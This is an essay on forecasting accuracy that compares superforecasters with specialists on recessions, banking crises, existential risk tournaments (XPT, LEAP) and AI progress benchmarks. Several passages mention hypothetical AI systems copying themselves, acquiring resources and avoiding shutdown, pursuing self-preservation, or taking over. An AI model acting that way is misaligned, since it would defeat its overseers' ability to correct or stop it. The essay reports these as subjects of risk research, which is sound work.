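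These are claims by a company about its own product, although a newspaper's analysis supports part of them. They also concern routine questions. The Federal Reserve's committee meets eight times a year, publishes its reasoning and usually chooses between cutting rates, raising them and leaving them alone. Three years include only 24 meetings, and one good judgment about the direction of policy can produce several correct forecasts in a row. Futures prices also reflect what investors will pay for protection, so they are not pure forecasts. The results are a good reason to consult superforecasters about next month's interest rate, but they provide little evidence about whether the same people would have noticed in 2006 that banks were in danger.

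### Why so many economists missed it

An and colleagues consider two reasons economists may fail to forecast recessions. Economists may lack the information, because data arrive late and models are poor, or they may lack the incentive, because a false alarm hurts a forecaster's reputation more than a correct one helps it. An and colleagues lean toward the first explanation because the forecasters also missed strong booms, which a fear of raising false alarms about recessions would not explain.

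But a forecaster who only wants to stay close to everyone else would miss booms as well as recessions. Economists call this herding. Forecasters have reason to do it when people forgive a mistake that the whole profession made but remember one that a forecaster made alone. The economist Menzie Chinn, in a comment on Econbrowser's *Tales from the Tails of the WSJ Forecast*, called this "safety in numbers". He added that some forecasters want to stand out, and that nobody knows how far the two motives cancel. Herding would also fit 2022, since predicting a recession was safe once most others had done so, but so would an honest mistake that many people made for the same reason.

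Studies of individual forecasters count against herding as the main cause. Forecasters who copy the crowd should react too little to their own evidence, but Broer and Kohlhas found in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, trace such biases to overconfidence in private information. The average forecast can still move too slowly if each person reacts to their own evidence and ignores what the others know. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by pushing the average away from 50%. In 2023, squaring the odds would have made the economists' bad forecast worse by raising it from 65% to 78%.

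Many of the models that central banks relied on before 2008 had no banking sector, so they could not represent a bank run. Economists had also learned from an unusually calm period. By Scavette's dates, the United States was in recession for 17 of the 52 quarters from 1970 to 1982, but for only 6 of the 100 from 1983 to 2007. Anyone who took the later period as the norm would have expected recessions about a fifth as often as in the earlier one.

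Some specialists did give warnings. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole that modern finance might have made a severe crisis more likely. Part of his argument was that fund managers earned more for high returns, lost little if a rare disaster struck, and could avoid looking worse than their rivals by herding into the same risks. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, dismissed Rajan's premise as misguided.

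Career incentives may have made that audience unreceptive, but Rajan's warning was also hard to use. He said the chance of a meltdown was greater but still small, and gave no figure or date. The department he led also produced the IMF's growth forecasts, which were no more useful as warnings. An and colleagues' data include 70 recessions from before the Great Recession, and the IMF's forecasts from April of the year before each one predicted none of them.

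When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. After a British Academy forum on her question, Besley and Hennessy (2009) sent her an answer, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had repeatedly worried that markets were underpricing risk, and the Bank of England had issued many warnings in its twice-yearly reports. Besley and Hennessy blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

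That answer is generous to economists. An institution that warns of danger twice a year will have warned before any crisis, and unless it gives probabilities, nobody can tell a serious warning from a routine one. Hodgson, in *Letter to the Queen*, thought the answer inadequate and organised a rival letter, which blamed economists' training for putting mathematical technique ahead of history and institutions. Forecasters could at least have consulted the historical record.

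### The base rate in other countries' crises

Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response to the 2008 financial crisis, have all described such crises as unpredictable. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) disputes this. Someone who looked only at the United States since the Second World War would have found few banking crises, but the paper identifies 50 across 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, about 4% a year for each country. At that rate, a country has a 64% chance of at least one crisis in 25 years.

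A flat 4% doesn't help anyone decide when to worry, so the researchers looked for conditions that came before crises. They put a country in the "household red zone" if three-year growth in household debt relative to the economy was in the top fifth of all cases and house price growth was in the top third. The "business red zone" uses company debt and share prices, and the "yellow zone" in the table uses lower cutoffs. In normal times, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%.

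| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises that the signal preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

The either-zone signal preceded nearly two thirds of the crises, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. Economists' growth forecasts, by contrast, gave hardly any false alarms and predicted hardly any recessions a year ahead. The researchers argue that the signal's false alarms were fairly harmless, because growth after them was close to normal. Their argument doesn't account for what a government would have lost by responding with higher interest rates or limits on lending.

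The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Over that period, the researchers' estimated probability of a crisis there within three years, which also accounts for overheating in other countries, rose from 31% to 51%. The crisis began in 2007, so the 2002 and 2003 alarms count as false under their three-year rule. An official who had acted on the first alarm would have looked wrong for five years, which shows how a warning can harm the person who gives it.

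Greenwood and colleagues published after the crisis, and warning signs are easier to find in hindsight. But they report similar results when they use only the data available at each date, and when they end the sample before 2008. They also cite a 2002 study by Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, both then at the BIS, which showed that rapid growth of credit and asset prices predicted banking crises in 34 countries. A policymaker in 2005 could therefore have found a useful base rate by asking specialists in credit instead of specialists in growth. A generalist trained to look for reference classes might also have found it.

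The table has fewer independent cases than it appears to, because countries often stay in a red zone for several years and many of the crises began together in 2007 and 2008. The highest figure, 79%, is based on 19 country-years.

A wide reference class can also mislead. Three standard lists of banking crises give yearly rates of 4.0%, 3.6% and 2.6%. The rates differ partly because the lists cover different countries and years, and partly because historians disagree about what counts as a crisis. One list includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that the other two leave out. Pooling 42 countries also assumes that their banks fail for similar reasons. The economists who expected a recession in 2023 were also misled by a reference class, the earlier periods when central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation.

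A forecaster who finds no base rate for a danger should check whether the reference class is too narrow before calling the danger new. Looking at other countries worked for banking crises because banks had failed there too. Widening the class helps less with nuclear war, where the added cases are false alarms and conventional wars.

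## Why do the groups still disagree after months of argument?

If specialists and generalists disagreed only because each group knew things the other did not, their forecasts should converge after enough discussion. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament that supplied some of the nuclear forecasts discussed earlier, the two groups were paid to argue for four months, and their forecasts barely changed.

### The tournament

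The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, while 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. The tournament had 59 questions and four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote up their reasons.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that feedback on such dangers comes too slowly for an ordinary forecasting tournament. For questions about dates after 2030, the XPT therefore paid people for correctly predicting what the other specialists and superforecasters would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants had a financial reason to persuade each other.

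The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

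The AI rows count only AI specialists, about 30 people. Some summaries give their extinction forecast as 3.9%, but the Forecasting Research Institute's tables give 3%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports the same findings. The institute called a few participants back in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their forecasts.

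Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI specialists. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because fewer people answered.) The specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

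### Eight weeks on AI alone

Critics of the XPT said that its participants had covered too many topics to argue properly about any of them. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the project recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them, and several had good forecasting records. The two groups were therefore divided by how worried they were about AI, and only roughly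 by whether they were specialists or generalists.

Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks of forum debate and video calls, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

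Little of even that small movement came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously that spring. Only one of the six cited what looks like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change someone's forecast for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each crux they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These numbers constrain each other, because a consistent forecaster's view today has to equal the average of the two views they might hold later, weighted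 by how likely each is:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the sceptics' approximate numbers in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). They saw about a 1% chance of such a finding, which would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For these numbers to be consistent, their forecast without such a finding would be about 0.09%. The sceptics were therefore about 99% sure that the answer would barely change their forecast.

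Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that this crux would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. No other crux would narrow it much more. The researchers did not ask how people would react if several cruxes were resolved the same way, and the effects cannot simply be added up, because one alarming result makes others more likely.

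The two groups would also have changed their minds in response to different evidence. Evidence about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would have moved the concerned group most. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic growth and most measures of AI ability would have changed neither group's views much, so officials should not expect those indicators to settle the argument.

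### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned group). Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

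The groups therefore disagree largely about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. If the sceptics had spread the 30% evenly over the thousand years, they would have given about a 2.3% chance of a severe outcome before 2100, far above the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. So they must have expected most of the danger to come later or to fall short of ending civilisation. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, and the concerned group gave 32%, so the severity of the outcome accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

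It's hard to know how much to trust the groups' agreement on the thousand-year forecasts. Nobody has a record of forecasting over such a long period, and the forecasts of 30% and 40% may partly be numbers people give when they have little idea. Many participants said their long-run forecasts were very uncertain.

### Did they talk past each other?

Participants in the XPT had many reasons not to engage. The organisers asked them to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more. One participant reported waiting more than a week for replies. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that many colleagues saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closer (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*,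 2023).

The adversarial collaboration removed most of these obstacles. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour calls between opponents. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side's case mostly matched what that side had written. Karger told 80,000 Hours there was no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

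The match was not perfect. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out one of the concerned side's arguments, that human survival requires many things to go right. The researchers also acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. They had deliberately chosen people who already held opposite views and could defend them, and such people are harder to persuade than people who are still deciding.

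*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a discussion at Harvard University. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Self-described experts who changed their estimates only lowered them, but there were too few experts to draw a conclusion. One evening of argument seems to shift opinions that people have barely formed. This doesn't show that the new opinions are more accurate.

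### Slow change and extinct mammals

A better explanation is that the groups began with different ideas of what normally happens. Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament* that they gave similar answers where there was clear past data, such as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They also agreed on how AI would perform on three standard tests by 2030, but they disagreed about things that had never happened.

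In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which gives a base rate near zero. The concerned group tended to start from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, and the extinctions of large mammals that followed on most continents, which gives an alarmingly high base rate. Neither reference class includes a case of people losing control of a machine more capable than themselves.

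The groups also placed different weight on arguments with many steps. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong. If it required five, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about 3%. Some concerned participants said that survival would require many things to go right. If it required five, each with a 90% chance, the chance that at least one failed would be 41%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different assumptions about which outcome requires many things to happen, and neither forecasting skill nor technical knowledge obviously settles which assumption is right.

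*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, supports this reading. For existential risk, it traced about 40% of the root disagreements to different models of cause and effect, 26% to different forecasts, 11% to different values and only 4% to different definitions.

People who gave higher estimates for AI in the XPT also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing more about AI can't explain a higher estimate for nuclear war, but a general belief that the world is fragile could, as could a habit of overestimating very unlikely events. The institute found that this habit was strong among the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Nobody has run the same experiment on specialists or superforecasters. Superforecasters are probably less easily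 swayed by wording, but the gap between 0.12% and 20% could partly reflect differences in how people use small numbers.

### Who counted as a specialist

People who study a danger usually thought it was serious before they began. About 42% of the XPT's specialists, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and prioritises preventing human extinction. The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and the specialists who stayed to the end were a minority willing to spend months discussing extinction risks with strangers.

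This makes the specialists' median a poor guide to what the whole profession thinks, but it does not show that the median is wrong. Some people may attend such meetups because they examined the arguments and found them sound, and other AI experts may have thought less about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", an idea central to the case for worry. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. A minister who asks for "the AI experts' view" could therefore get either, depending on which experts are invited.

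The reciprocal scores offer some evidence against the most worried specialists. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were about the long run, perhaps because most of their colleagues agreed with them. The five AI specialists who best predicted others' answers gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, against 3% for all the AI specialists. But five people is a small sample, and the scores may measure knowledge of other people's opinions more than skill at forecasting. The superforecasters were no better than the specialists at predicting the specialists' answers. Their lead in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

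Forecasts also depend on which generalists make them. In 2022 Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose nuclear estimates Scoblic disputed, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. But Metaculus users, answering a question very similar to the XPT's, put the chance at 6% that summer and 15% a year later. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk. A policymaker who decides to defer to calibrated generalists on AI still has to choose which ones, and that choice can matter as much as the choice between generalists and specialists.

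### Peers and reputations

People may also hold on to forecasts for reasons unrelated to evidence. Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were weighing clues impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation, which is easier when no outcome will embarrass them. As support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where someone would soon check.

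That pattern has an innocent explanation as well. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

The adversarial collaboration found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people trust their peers to notice new evidence than because they want to fit in. Either way, a group whose members watch each other can keep the same view for a long time. One XPT participant blamed strong team identities for the stubbornness. A commenter on the collaboration argued that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters have something to lose too. Their reputation rests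 on methods that begin with base rates, and accepting the case for AI risk would mean admitting that those methods fail on the biggest question they have faced.

Nobody has measured how much any of this matters. Scores on the XPT's short-run questions do not settle the disagreement either, since the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

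### The 2026 forecasts and the meaning of "catastrophe"

Superforecasters are at least as worried as specialists about some AI dangers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025, asked about the risks in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026 (the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters thought the event would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Smaller accidents and cyberattacks are common, so generalists can find reference classes for this danger, and superforecasters and experts again nearly agreed.

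For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the institute's summary gives medians only for the LEAP experts, and only under hypothetical scenarios. They gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Even the higher figure is below the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP experts are different people, and their lower estimates after four years of fast progress suggest that the XPT had recruited unusually worried specialists.

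The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems much more pessimistic, but it used a far lower threshold for catastrophe than the XPT. In the study, 272 experts rated 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that "catastrophe" in the study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The XPT's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

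| Panel | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 272 AI experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| LEAP, AI experts | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% |
| LEAP, AI experts | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) to 1% (rapid progress) |
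| XPT, AI specialists | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% |
| XPT, AI specialists | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 | 0.02% |

(The 16% multiplies the LEAP experts' 62% for 2050 by the one-in-four chance they gave that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031.)

Everyone in the table is an AI expert of some kind, and the deadlines are almost the same, yet the probabilities range from over 10% to 0.02%. Most of that range comes from different definitions, and the rest from real disagreement. If the 18 risks in the MIT study were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but it is probably still well above LEAP's 16% for an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. The MIT definition's clause about democracy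 and privacy may explain some of the gap, as may the way it counts financial losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion within five years if a panellist added the years together instead of looking for a single event.

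## Who has been closer on AI so far?

No one can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe. But forecasters have also predicted many nearer-term outcomes, such as AI's test scores and revenue, and some of those results are now known. Superforecasters and specialists both usually expected too little progress, and until 2025 the superforecasters usually expected less than the specialists.

### The first results from the XPT

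In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the XPT questions whose outcomes were known. Three were about benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes.

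| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were wrong in the same direction, but the specialists were less wrong on every question listed. Combining the two groups' forecasts would not have helped officials much, since the average for the Olympiad was only about 5%.

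The specialists gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes resulted largely from the same surprise, that language models improved faster than nearly anyone expected after 2022, so together they are probably little stronger evidence than a single ratio of three or four. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but that would require the outcomes to be independent, and they are far from it.

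The specialists may have been closer because they knew more about AI. They may also expect more from new technology in general, as the XPT's climate results suggest. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected more progress in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate.

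An earlier contest gave a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Progress on tests such as MATH went far beyond what most forecasters thought likely. The forecasters who were furthest off, whom the review calls superforecasters, came from Hypermind, the company behind the Johns Hopkins disease tournament. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Anyone can join Metaculus, so a lack of formal expertise can't fully explain the Hypermind forecasters' errors. In the second year the machine learning researchers became better calibrated, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

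### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with events up to October 2026. He has a stake in the verdict because he argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. The panel's own reports confirm most of the forecasts he used.

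| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 20.5% | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
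| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The top row comes from METR, whose tests for dangerous abilities supplied one of the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that already matched the public's end-of-year forecast and nearly matched the other groups'.

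FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to score 90% or more on it by 2030. The experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, were too low, but the misses look worse than they were because the set was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% shortly after the survey, a level the median expert had expected only by the end of 2030. A reader pointed out below the post that the set had 15 problems, so the model had solved five, while the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15 problems.

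A year after the forecasts, OpenAI announced its solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. One event can't refute a 20% forecast, though it can refute the more extreme forecasts, which were common on the panel. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of the experts gave the 2030 date a probability of 10% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 50%. The experts differed far more among themselves than they did, as a group, from the superforecasters.

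Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did better. The older XPT results fit that ranking well. In the newer results, the main gap is between the public and the other two groups, since experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers on METR's tasks and on the Millennium problems. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. A policymaker who concluded from the XPT that superforecasters always expect slower AI progress than experts would now be out of date.

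### Right about the economy

Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Years earlier, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament, which found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated several other measures, including economic ones to a lesser extent.

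Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave 40% for a Millennium problem, compared the difference to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly when he spoke to the Forecasting Research Institute. Driverless cars may work well, but each city has its own regulators and the cars have to arrive one city at a time. Knowing how institutions behave is useful here, and generalists have plenty of practice with them.

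Use at work is harder to judge. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%, so the panel seems to have underestimated again. But Murphy and colleagues note that the survey gave a baseline of 2% for late 2024, which economists later revised to about 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, the panel predicted a doubling when the real increase was about 40%. The forecasters therefore overestimated growth, and their forecast of the level was too low because the survey's baseline was too low.

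Revenue is the clear exception to slow diffusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure, but correcting it would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many had assumed it would double or triple. The same people overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

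### Why starting from the past went wrong

Good forecasters learn to assume that things will stay roughly as they are or keep changing at their usual pace. This assumption worked well over the whole XPT, where individual superforecasters and specialists both failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Most of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

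Simple forecasting rules can greatly underestimate the length of task that AI will be able to handle. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length doubles every four months. A rule of no change predicts one hour a year from now. Over the past year the length rose from 7.5 minutes to 60, so a straight line adds another 52.5 minutes and predicts a little under two hours. If the doubling continues, the length will be eight hours.

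Forecasters who accept that the quantity doubles still have to decide how fast. From a start of 1.5 hours in April 2026, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, while Todd's forecast of six hours implies one every four. The two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two after eight months, but over three years the slower rate gives growth of about 35 times and the faster rate 512 times. Todd says he made a milder version of the experts' mistake in early 2025. It was unclear then whether a recent speed-up would last, and he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

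Steady doubling is easy to miss in percentages. A test score that rises from 2% to 4% seems to have barely moved, but it has doubled, and three more doublings take it to 32%. Todd says this was another reason forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress.

Base rates failed on the Millennium problems for a related reason. Many of the panellists who gave low forecasts argued that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. That is a rate for human mathematicians, and it contains no information about a solver whose ability is growing quickly. Subject knowledge also misled some people. One mathematician on the panel argued that known techniques can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. This is true, but it did not show that AI was far from solving a Millennium problem. Some low forecasts were more reasonable, because the prize's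 rules require at least two years between a published solution and an award, and those panellists were partly forecasting that delay.

It is also unsafe to assume that a fast trend will continue. People who expected in 2022 that green hydrogen was about to become cheap were wrong. Forecasters need a reason to expect continued growth, such as evidence that whatever drives it will still be there next year. AI specialists are well placed to judge that, and it may be the most useful thing a generalist can ask them.

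### Which specialists?

Specialists disagreed among themselves about AI more than they disagreed with superforecasters. Academic researchers' forecasts were among the slowest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the field's leading venues. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than a similar survey had found one year before. An estimate that moves that far in a year was not firmly held. Todd cites a follow-up survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, in which the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium kind was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution less than two years after that survey.

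These are the people a minister would naturally call AI experts, yet most of them evidently did not know how fast the field was moving, even though they published in it. A researcher who has spent years on one method may know its weaknesses very well but have little reason to track the progress of the whole field.

The 421 people in the Epoch AI survey were younger and closer to the newest models. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Asked to forecast a year ahead, they did well on benchmarks:

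| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |

Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Those with later forecasts scored slightly better, though the difference was too small to be meaningful, so that belief was not what made them accurate. Forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting three, as XPT participants did. This group was most likely accurate because they followed the benchmarks closely and knew how quickly scores had been rising.

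Among LEAP's experts, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy work, and few were statistically significant.

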